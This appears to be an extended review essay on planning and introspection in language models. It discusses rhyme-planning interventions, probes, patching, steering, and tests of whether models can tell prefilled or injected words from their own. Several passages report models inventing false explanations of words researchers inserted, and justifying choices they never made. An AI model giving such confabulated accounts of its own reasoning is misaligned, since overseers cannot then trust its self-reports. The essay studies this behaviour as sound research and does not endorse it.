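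The team then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this changed the middle of the line as well as its end. The comparison beginning "like a starving", which suits a rabbit, also disappeared. The team also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break. The model often ended the line on "green" even when this spoiled the rhyme. For example, after "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

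The team tried such a change at each position in one poem, and it worked only at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, considers this the sharpest evidence of planning, because the line break comes several words before the word that changes.

The evidence has limits. When the team added planned words to a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may sometimes write a line without planning its last word. As Jacopin notes, they didn't report how strong their changes were, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are private.

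The result with "green" shows that a feature added at the line break can direct the whole line. The feature looks unlike an intention in one respect, because a poet who realised that "green" doesn't rhyme with "Claude" would have a reason to reconsider, and the model went ahead anyway. But the added feature may have been too strong for the rest of the model to override, so the result is only weak evidence about how the model treats plans it forms itself.

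### Reading a later word and showing that it matters

Many studies of planning use a probe, a small program that researchers train to predict some fact about a text from a model's activations. If a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, those activations contain information about the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model always output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict several later numbers from its activations, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan.

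Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and researchers might stop it from writing "Austin" by removing that representation. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so there is probably no backward planning.

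A better test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which is likely to continue with "an accountant". The model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun, but the right choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tried such sentences on five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the largest model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

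The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the models in between did better as they got larger. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned noun, models that had correctly chosen "an" did worse. Making those features five times as strong greatly improved performance in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the more common article and a model can produce it by default.

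One simpler explanation is that "accountant" and "an" often occur together, so the feature for one might directly promote the other. Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features to isolate any direct effect, and most of the improvement disappeared. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for another of their tasks, which begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and needs "is" because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but did not use it in time to choose the right verb, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

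The accountant feature determines, or helps determine, a later word and guides the choice of an earlier one. This is part of what an intention does, though the feature does it only one word ahead.

### Rhyming with little planning

A couplet requires a model to look further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line without much of a plan. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal that a line of verse is about to end became active. These made the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring the sound of "stayed" forward, which eventually led to "laid".

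Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by intervening at the end of the first line, where they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers cut the last word from both the original lines and the lines written after the intervention, then had the models complete both sets while steering them towards the new rhyme again. The models produced it about equally often in each set, so the wording of the altered lines suited the new rhyme no better than that of the originals.

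The larger models sometimes planned a short phrase. In a small minority of couplets, for instance, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features to models continuing simple stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

Maar and colleagues attributed more planning to the 23 open models they studied, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines for each of two rhymes, then used the difference between the averages to steer the model. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

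Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by taking a second line that a model had written, removing its last word, hiding the first line, and having the model finish it again. If the line had been leading up to its rhyme, the model should still tend to find a word with the right sound. Every model did so more often than chance, and they conclude that models with as few as 1 billion parameters plan. They also steered models towards a particular answer to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye", and the models switched from "an" to "a" to match.

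The rhyme test shows that the middle of a line gives clues to its ending, but planning isn't the only explanation. "Night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound. After a line about the night, a model may write about gold and shadows, and those words could suggest "light" to anyone, even if the model had not chosen an ending. It would be useful to compare these lines with second lines that the models write after the same first lines when told not to rhyme.

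### Where a plan would have to be

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and interventions on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and did so better in larger models. In Gemma 3, a probe at the line break was more accurate than one at the next word, by up to 11 percentage points in the smallest model and up to 38 in the largest. But in ordinary prose, probes predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency.

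To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activations from one poem into another, a method known as patching. For example, they took a poem whose first line ended in "fright" and patched in activations from a version that ended in "fear". In one successful case, the model completed the second line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with a word that was not in its text. They patched either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme:

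| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the line break, and no other model exceeded 7%. Ma and Rui used five pairs of poems, with 20 completions for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too large for that to matter. They also traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another.

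Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B have information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently don't use it. They rely on the word "fright" itself while they write the second line. This affects how to interpret the results of Maar and colleagues, who could steer every model at the last word of the first line but got a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word may change a plan for the next rhyme, or it may only change the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with, in which case the model could still be improvising. An effect at the line break is harder to explain this way, because a line break has no sound to rhyme with.

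### Small models that seem to improvise

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two still smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, reproduced Anthropic's finding that a change affects the rhyme at only one position. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction stating that this position was the last token before the rhyming word and that changes at the line break did not affect the rhyme. A change made just before a word can alter that word whether or not the model had planned it, so the result was not evidence of planning.

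Jacopin's later study used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a poem after Jacopin added a feature for "around" and suppressed features for the poem's own rhyme at the preceding line break. The change was strong enough to make "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line typically still ended on the poem's rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

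The transcoder might have missed whatever features carry the plan, so Jacopin ran another test without it, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced all the activations at one poem's line break with those from the other's, and Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. It switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a switch in about 1.4% of lines. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so the model had some record of the preceding word there, but it didn't use that record to choose the rhyme.

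In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the couplet about the carrot, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They looked for a feature that represented a later word and that, when suppressed, would change the next word, some of the words in between, and the later word itself, but they found none. Features for "habit" began to matter only at the last step, where the sound of "grab it" and the idea of compulsion in "had to" together seem to have produced the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both wrote a line that rhymes and makes sense, but in different ways.

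The same small model, Gemma 2 2B, did plan in some programming tasks, though it improvised in others. In one task, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. When the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature for the "1" that would come eight tokens later was already active. After Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

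### Why the results disagree

Differences in model size probably explain part of the disagreement. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is roughly a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models in the stress test. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting easier ways to predict text. Pretraining also puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model always sees the correct text so far. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. If so, the leading models of late 2026 may plan more than any of the open models in these experiments.

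Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B relies on the last word of the first line, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B uses the line break. Ma and Rui don't know what feature of Gemma's design or training accounts for this.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of method. Jacopin found that replacing one added feature with another in the same model changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. Even the larger effect left the probability of the chosen word below 1%, so a large ratio can correspond to a change that readers would almost never notice.

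A failed search doesn't prove that there is no plan, either. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, distinguishes information about the future in a model's activations, the processing that constructs it, and its influence on what the model does. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Sion also found that when a probe seemed to detect the path a model had not chosen, its result could have come from detecting the chosen path and eliminating it. When this was ruled out, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Sion points out that such a failure shows only what that probe could not find in that place. Jacopin's last test has the same kind of limit, although it is more convincing because it replaced everything at the line break.

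However, researchers who ask the same question mostly agree. Ma and Rui confirmed their patching results with steering, and Maar and colleagues independently found that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break. Much of the remaining dispute is about what to call a model that keeps referring back to "fright" and finds a rhyme near the end of the line. Such a model takes account of a requirement it will have to meet later. But if it doesn't represent a particular ending in advance, it seems closer to following a rule about rhyme than to intending a word.

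### Longer distances

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for outputs such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For sentences of up to ten words, it almost always got the length exactly right. They found three attention heads that compare the current position with the required length, and whose combined output is greatest just before the end. When they patched in the activations for a shorter length, the model became much more likely to write the final word early. The model also uses these heads when nobody has specified a length, for example when it predicts where a tweet quoted in a news article will end.

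The experiment shows Llama guiding its sentence towards a set goal and tracking how far it has to go. It isn't evidence that Llama forms plans of its own, because Llama didn't choose to end on "telescope". The same model made almost no use of the line break in Ma and Rui's couplets, so a model can steer towards a distant word in one task and show no sign of it in another.

Writing a story requires planning events as well as words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. GPT-6 Sol then marked the main events and sorted them by type, according to whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes trained on a model's activations at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based only on how common each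 type was.

But Jung and colleagues also trained predictors that used only the text of the story so far, and the probes clearly outperformed these only for the next event. For later events, much of what the probes detected may be what an attentive reader could guess from the text. For example, a reader might expect a quarrel if two characters have been hiding a debt from each other for three pages.

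They also tried steering two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships. This worked at high strengths in OLMo 3.1 32B, but somewhat reduced the quality of the stories. It didn't work in a pilot with Gemma 4 31B, although the next event was at least as easy to read from Gemma's activations as from OLMo's. The steering in OLMo continued throughout the story, so the result doesn't show that the model had decided on a quarrel in advance. None of these experiments found a plan that lasts as long as the novelist's decision about the cold house.

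### Whether internal features can show intention

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods that look inside a model are "too fragile" a basis for ascribing intentions to it. They object to the procedure of listing what intentions do, finding a promising internal state and checking it against the list. Iwan Williams's mixed verdict on intention-like representations, for example, rests partly on features like those in the rhyme experiment. These features can direct what a model writes, concern words some distance away and leave details open. It is less clear that they involve commitment, because a rhyme the model doesn't use can still influence the line.

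Friedman and Duede reply that people often make plans with a fallback in mind. A poet aiming for "rabbit" might deliberately choose words that would also allow "habit". The influence of the unused rhyme could therefore be a sign of indecision or of sensible planning, and examining the feature in isolation won't reveal which. They want researchers to start by observing behaviour in many contexts, varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the tools available to the model and its training. In an example they take from neuroscience, nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would conclude that birds can fly. They accept that work on the inside of models may produce important results, but doubt that it will be even the largest part of the explanation.

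A single feature is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin's results show that findings can depend heavily on which feature a researcher picks, and Anthropic's team found planned words in only about half of their poems. But fragile methods are more trustworthy when different ones agree, as they do about Gemma 3 27B. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Nobody could have known from the couplets alone that Claude planned "rabbit" and Gemma improvised "habit".

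The force of the objection also depends on what an intention is. An interpretationist could be satisfied with the varied behavioural tests that Friedman and Duede recommend, and would treat the features as extra evidence at most. On Davidson's account, researchers must ask what caused the words. Interventions address that question, and researchers still measure their effects in behaviour, by counting the lines that the model writes.

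The two approaches could be combined to investigate the fallback. A line that begins "His hunger was" can end in either "rabbit" or "habit", but once it continues with "like a starving", "habit" hardly fits. If "habit" is a fallback, it should influence the line while both endings are possible and lose that influence after "like a starving". If it still influences the line after that, the model seems more likely to have two competing tendencies than a plan with an alternative.

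A planned word also shows that a model intends to write well only if the model has a purpose for it. Researchers could ask a model for a love letter by a character in a novel who writes badly, look for a feature for "bird" that is active before the model writes "caged", and suppress it. If the model was aiming for a bad image, it should replace the bird with another worn image, such as a locked door. Suppressing the feature in the novelist's own narration should lead the model to a fresh image. If the model writes the locked door in both places, it may have planned the bird without a purpose for it.

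## Whether models can tell what they meant to say

A model might plan an image without being able to report the plan. A novelist who means to write "pipe" and finds "pine" on the page can say at once which word she meant, an ability that is part of what Anscombe called practical knowledge. Language models also say what they meant in their drafts, but they could be inferring this from the text, as an outsider would. To find out whether models use anything besides the text, researchers have inserted words into the models' answers and changed the activations that came before those words.

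### Disowning a word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, all much less capable than the company's models of late 2026. The model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to answer immediately with the word it thought of. Lindsey prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

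A model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could recompute what it would have said about a crooked painting and find that "bread" is an unlikely answer, which an outside observer could also do. Or it could use the prediction it had already made before "bread" appeared, which may still be present in its activations at the earlier tokens.

Lindsey used steering to distinguish the two. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while it read the sentence about the painting, before the inserted word, and asked the same question as before. The model accepted "bread" as intentional more often, even though the text was unchanged.

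The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Adding the pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say that word, did not have a similar effect. The pattern for the inserted word also made the model more likely to accept the word as intended than a pattern for an unrelated word did, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect in every model, since they use the layer and steering strength that worked best for that model.

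The model's verdict on whether it meant to say a word depends partly on its activations before that word, which no reader of the transcript can see. It is less clear whether those activations record what the model was going to say. Steering may have changed the model's associations with the sentence. If steering linked a crooked painting to bread, the model could judge "bread" reasonable without consulting any such record. Lindsey checked whether the steered model could still copy out the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while having strange associations with it. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between working from the bare text and consulting a finished prediction.

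The result does fit Anscombe's account in one respect, because a model that calls "bread" an accident treats the word as the mistake, just as Anscombe's shopper treats a mismatch with his list as a mistake in what he bought. But Lindsey gave the model "accident" as one of two possible answers, so the model may have picked it only because it suited an odd word better than the other answer did.

### Invented explanations

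When steering led Claude Opus 4.1 to accept a word, the model also explained why the word had come to mind. These explanations were false, because Lindsey had inserted the word. In one case, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In another, it began to justify the word "bread", recognised that its justification was bizarre, and backed away from it.

Models also invent explanations when they aren't steered. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", Cetoli replaced it with an unrelated word and had the model continue from the altered text. When "Rowboat" appeared in Qwen2.5 72B's answer about the number of days in a week, the model wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" instead, adding "My mistake!" When "scarf" appeared in one of Gemma 3 27B's answers,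 the model wrote that it had been trying to be playful.

The model's remark about the rowboat is half right. The model had not meant to write "Rowboat", but the mistake was not its own. Cetoli had inserted the word, and the text it replaced was not "That's all!" If a person had made the same remark, most listeners would have believed that she remembered what she was about to say.

Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to remember. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model is supposed to have secretly chosen one of ten possibilities. Two models recovered the choice in all 160 cases when it was already in their context. When no choice had been made, their answers were spread over the ten possibilities. After one was drawn at random and became part of the conversation, the models gave explanations that fit it.

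The same could happen with the pipe. If the random draw picks "pipe" and the user asks why, the model's answer may be that a pipe suits the cold house. Had the draw picked "drum", the answer might have been that a drum suits a frightened heart. Either reason could justify keeping the word, but neither would explain why it is there. On Davidson's account, a reason the model produces only after the draw can't be the reason it acted on.

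### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey also asked models directly about changes to their activations. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in half of the trials. Lindsey then steered the model towards a word and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

Lindsey counted a model's correct answer about its internal state as introspection only if the answer depended on that state and the model had not worked it out by reading its own earlier output. A model that keeps mentioning the sea could infer that someone had steered it towards the sea, so it had to report the thought before it mentioned the word. Lindsey also required the model to represent that it was in that state, rather than simply say the word because of the steering, but had only indirect evidence that models met this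 requirement.

With steering at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without steering. Pretrained models without further training did no better than their false alarm rates would predict. The ability also depended on the question. When Lindsey steered Opus 4.1 and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the injected word.

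In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald distinguish noticing an injected thought from identifying it. They repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 words. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right word in at most 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

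Qwen named a specific wrong word 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words related to the injected ones. If the models had partial knowledge of the injected words, their mistakes should have been related to those words, as when someone who can't quite remember "harbour" says "port".

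Three further experiments support the same conclusion:

- Placing the injected word in the model's earlier reply, where it could read it, helped the models name the word more than it helped them notice the injection. For Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 and 11.4 percentage points.
- Ending the steering before Qwen began its answer hardly changed how often it noticed an injection, but at the later layers it mentioned the right word much less often.
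- Qwen gave its wrong guesses about 12 words into its answer. Right guesses came later, after about 43 words on average at one of the layers.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect that something is unusual, and that continued steering then sometimes pushes them towards the right word. They compare this to an influential 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

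Even the detection is fragile, because at many layers steering made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as if it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still find a real effect, because at the better settings the model reported injected thoughts more often than it made any absurd claim of this kind.

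If the same mechanism lies behind Lindsey's experiment with "bread", a model could disown the word without knowing what it had meant to say, because it would need only a signal that the word was out of place. But such a signal doesn't explain why a pattern for "bread" makes the model more willing to accept "bread" than a pattern for some other word does. The model must be sensitive to whether the pattern and the word match, though it could detect a match without being able to describe what it had meant to say.

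A harder test would be to ask the model what it had meant to say instead. Researchers could steer it towards "harbour" while it reads about the painting, stop the steering, insert "bread", and ask for the intended word. Because nothing in the text suggests a harbour, a model that regularly answered "harbour" would have recovered something specific from its earlier activations. If it answered "apple", it would only have noticed that something was wrong.

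### More certainty about its own text

Models may also recognise their own text without being asked. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that a trained model's entropy, the spread of its predictions, was three to four times lower when it continued its own text than when it read other text. Median entropy for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages.

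Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so comparing replies to the same prompts is more useful. Five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, each answered 20 questions and then read all five sets of answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Llama's result can't simply mean that its answers were the most predictable, because Qwen's entropy was lower on its own answers than on Llama's. The difference between a model's entropy on its own answers and on the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

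Pretraining alone did not produce the effect. In OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the effect first appeared after fine-tuning, and only when the text was in the model's own turn. After preference training, it also appeared when the same text was in the user's turn or outside any conversation. It is surprising that these two stages were enough to produce the effect, because neither trained the model on text it was writing at the time, and Asvin G. and Lindsey don't have a complete explanation.

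Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey added one token to a fixed text and measured how the model's entropy changed from H to H′. If S is the surprise of the added token, the change was roughly

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Entropy is average surprise, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. Suppose a model has written "her heart was a" with an entropy of 1.21 nats over the next word. "Caged", with a surprise of 0.69, gives (0.69 − 1.21)/1.21, or −0.43. "Stone", with a surprise of 2.08, gives 0.72. "Caged" should therefore leave the model more certain about what follows than "stone" does. The sensitivity a was similar in all the conditions tested. The constant β was near zero for web pages but strongly negative in a chat, where a model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

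Asvin G. and Lindsey also found patterns in Llama's activations that track how surprising the latest token was. Steering towards high surprise raised the model's entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. Other patterns tracked the entropy itself, but steering along these had almost no effect.

A model could have low surprise and low entropy without recognising the text as its own, as it would with a nursery rhyme it had memorised. Some researchers similarly explain self-preference as a preference for text that is easy to predict. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept Llama and the chat format the same but replaced its replies with those of a small Qwen model, and the patterns for surprise and entropy then pointed in almost unrelated directions. Llama's activations therefore differ with the source of the text, which suggests that more than predictability is involved, though the small model's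 replies may also have been worse or in a different style.

The effect also bears on whether any intentions belong to the model or to an author it simulates. When all five models played a pirate, each was still most certain about the text it had written itself. Llama was more certain when it read a text as the same character that had written it, and most certain when that character was its default assistant. So the effect depends on both the model and the role. But each model plays a pirate slightly differently, and a model could be familiar with its own style without having intended the words.

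### Settling on a topic before the first word

An intention should settle something before the agent acts. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight requests that left the topic open, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They collected 50 answers to each request from each version. On all eight requests, the post-trained version's answers covered fewer topics, and its most common topic made up a larger share of them than the pretrained version's did. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first word.

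Repetition alone doesn't establish that the model chose a food in advance. A loaded die usually lands on six, but the result isn't fixed before the throw. The model might likewise have a strong tendency to write about one food but settle on it only when it writes the name.

A second test comes closer to showing commitment. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked the model to describe haggis, took the opening "Haggis is" from its answer, and placed it at the start of an answer to the open request about food. In all eight domains, the trained model was less certain about the rest of its answer when the opening followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. The pretrained model showed the reverse, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrows down an otherwise very open answer.

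One would expect this uncertainty if the trained model had been about to discuss something else. A person who has decided to talk about pizza and hears herself start on haggis will hesitate over what comes next. But an open request to choose a food also calls for a different kind of answer. The model might normally begin by announcing its choice, so "Haggis is" would be an abrupt start, and the model could be uncertain how to continue even if haggis was the food it was most likely to choose. Repeating the test with an opening that announces haggis in the model's usual way would show how much of the uncertainty comes from the topic.

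### Changing the verdict after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B to say explicitly whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They told it there was a 50% chance of this. It had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of this, and then give a verdict.

As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for every token, and its attention mechanism consults them when it writes later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for one request with those for another and left the answer as it was. The swap reversed the verdict in both directions:

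| Request the model received | Its answer | Stored information after the swap | Verdict without the swap | Verdict with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | Written freely by the model | Describe haggis | Not inserted | Inserted |
| Think of a food | Begins with inserted text about haggis | Describe haggis | Inserted | Not inserted |

The swap produced a false report of insertion in all eight domains, though the timing mattered in some. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the opposite change in the five domains where the model reliably noticed a short insertion. This change lowered the probability the model gave to the verdict "inserted" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

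The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. Llama evidently doesn't need to keep a running judgement about whose words these are, because it can go back to the stored information when it has to judge. Ma and Rui similarly found that Llama 3.1 70B, when writing couplets, relied on the last word of the first line instead of carrying the rhyme forward.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored information as the model's intent. A simpler interpretation is that it is the model's record of the question. If a model has a record of being asked to describe haggis and finds an answer about pizza, it has good reason to suspect that someone else wrote the answer. An outsider who saw both would suspect the same. Likewise, "Haggis is" looks normal once the model has a record of being asked about haggis. In both cases the model could compare the answer with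 the request without consulting an intention.

This objection could be tested with two requests that both leave the choice open but usually lead the model to different foods. Suppose "Think of a food" leads to pizza and "Choose a dish" leads to sushi. An answer about pizza would suit either request. If replacing the stored information for the first request with that for the second still made the model deny that it had meant to give its answer about pizza, the stored information would have to include something about the model's choice.

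The experiment also casts doubt on the analysis the model writes before its verdict. In an ordinary trial with inserted text, Llama wrote that "reminiscent of a clear summer sky at dusk" was slightly more elaborate than its typical language. That may be true, but the swap can reverse the verdict without changing any phrase in the answer, so style can't fully explain how the model decides.

### Reacting without being able to report

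Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the explicit verdict draws on the same signal of surprise that affects entropy. They divided the effect of the swap into the part that lay in the directions of Llama's activations that carry information about surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Applying only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the remainder reversed it as fully as the whole swap had.

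A model could therefore react to an inserted word but be unable to report it, and Cetoli's results seem to fit this pattern. After an inserted word, the average surprise of the following tokens rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. The models remarked on an odd word in 1% to 46% of their answers, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than one answer in a thousand. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the problem in only 13% of its answers, while Qwen2.5 14B, which did so most often, had a rise of only 0.18 nats.

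Cetoli's test was severe because it replaced every "the", including those in any comment the model tried to make. Most answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. Nobody had told the models that interference was possible, and a typing error is a more natural guess. The results are better evidence that models can react to a substitution without reporting it than that they can't report one.

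Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar separation with whole passages. They used questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted a passage arguing for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these passages, depending on where they were inserted, and it disowned none of its own. With the prompts that worked best, it disowned 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect the prompts used.

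Disowning a passage and abandoning its argument were only loosely connected. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 did one without the other. Sometimes it went back to preferring indie games but said the passage praising blockbusters was its own, and sometimes it disowned the passage but kept its conclusion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models disowned a passage, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

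The return to indie games would count for more on Bratman's account, because an intention should persist through an interruption. The disowning would count for more on Anscombe's, provided the model didn't rely on style. A novelist who recognises that a paragraph isn't hers because she never uses semicolons is observing her own work as a critic would. If Opus 4.5 disowns a passage mainly because of the style, its verdict is closer to the critic's.

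### Judgements that another model could make

A hungry person normally knows she is hungry in a way nobody else does, which philosophers call privileged access. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), privileged access matters for language models because a model's report about itself might depend on its internal states or be an inference from evidence anyone could use.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. They tested whether models could introspect on their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Models generally said that their temperature was high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. In the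 2025 version of the paper, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model could.

The definition helps with the caged bird example. When a model calls the image overused, another model could usually do the same. To count as evidence of the first model's own standard, the remark should be a better predictor of what that model writes than an outsider's judgement is.

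Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a test of this kind on judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared each model's answers to questions with its probabilities, which show directly which sentences it is more likely to write. They found that the answers were often correct, but found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers did.

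*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this conclusion rests on failing to find an effect, which is weaker than showing that there is none. It adds that if the conclusion were right, a model's explicit judgements might draw on something like factual knowledge, such as knowing a bread recipe, while its writing draws on knowledge that it can't state. This is close to Ryle's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how. A model could have both, and its remark about worn images might still come from knowledge that has little to do with how it writes.

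### Predicting one's own answers and stories

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical cases without writing out any reasoning. For instance, a model had to give the second letter of the answer it would produce if asked to complete a given sentence. The models did this poorly at first, so the researchers trained each one on thousands of examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. They also trained other models on the same examples to see whether those models could learn to predict its behaviour equally well.

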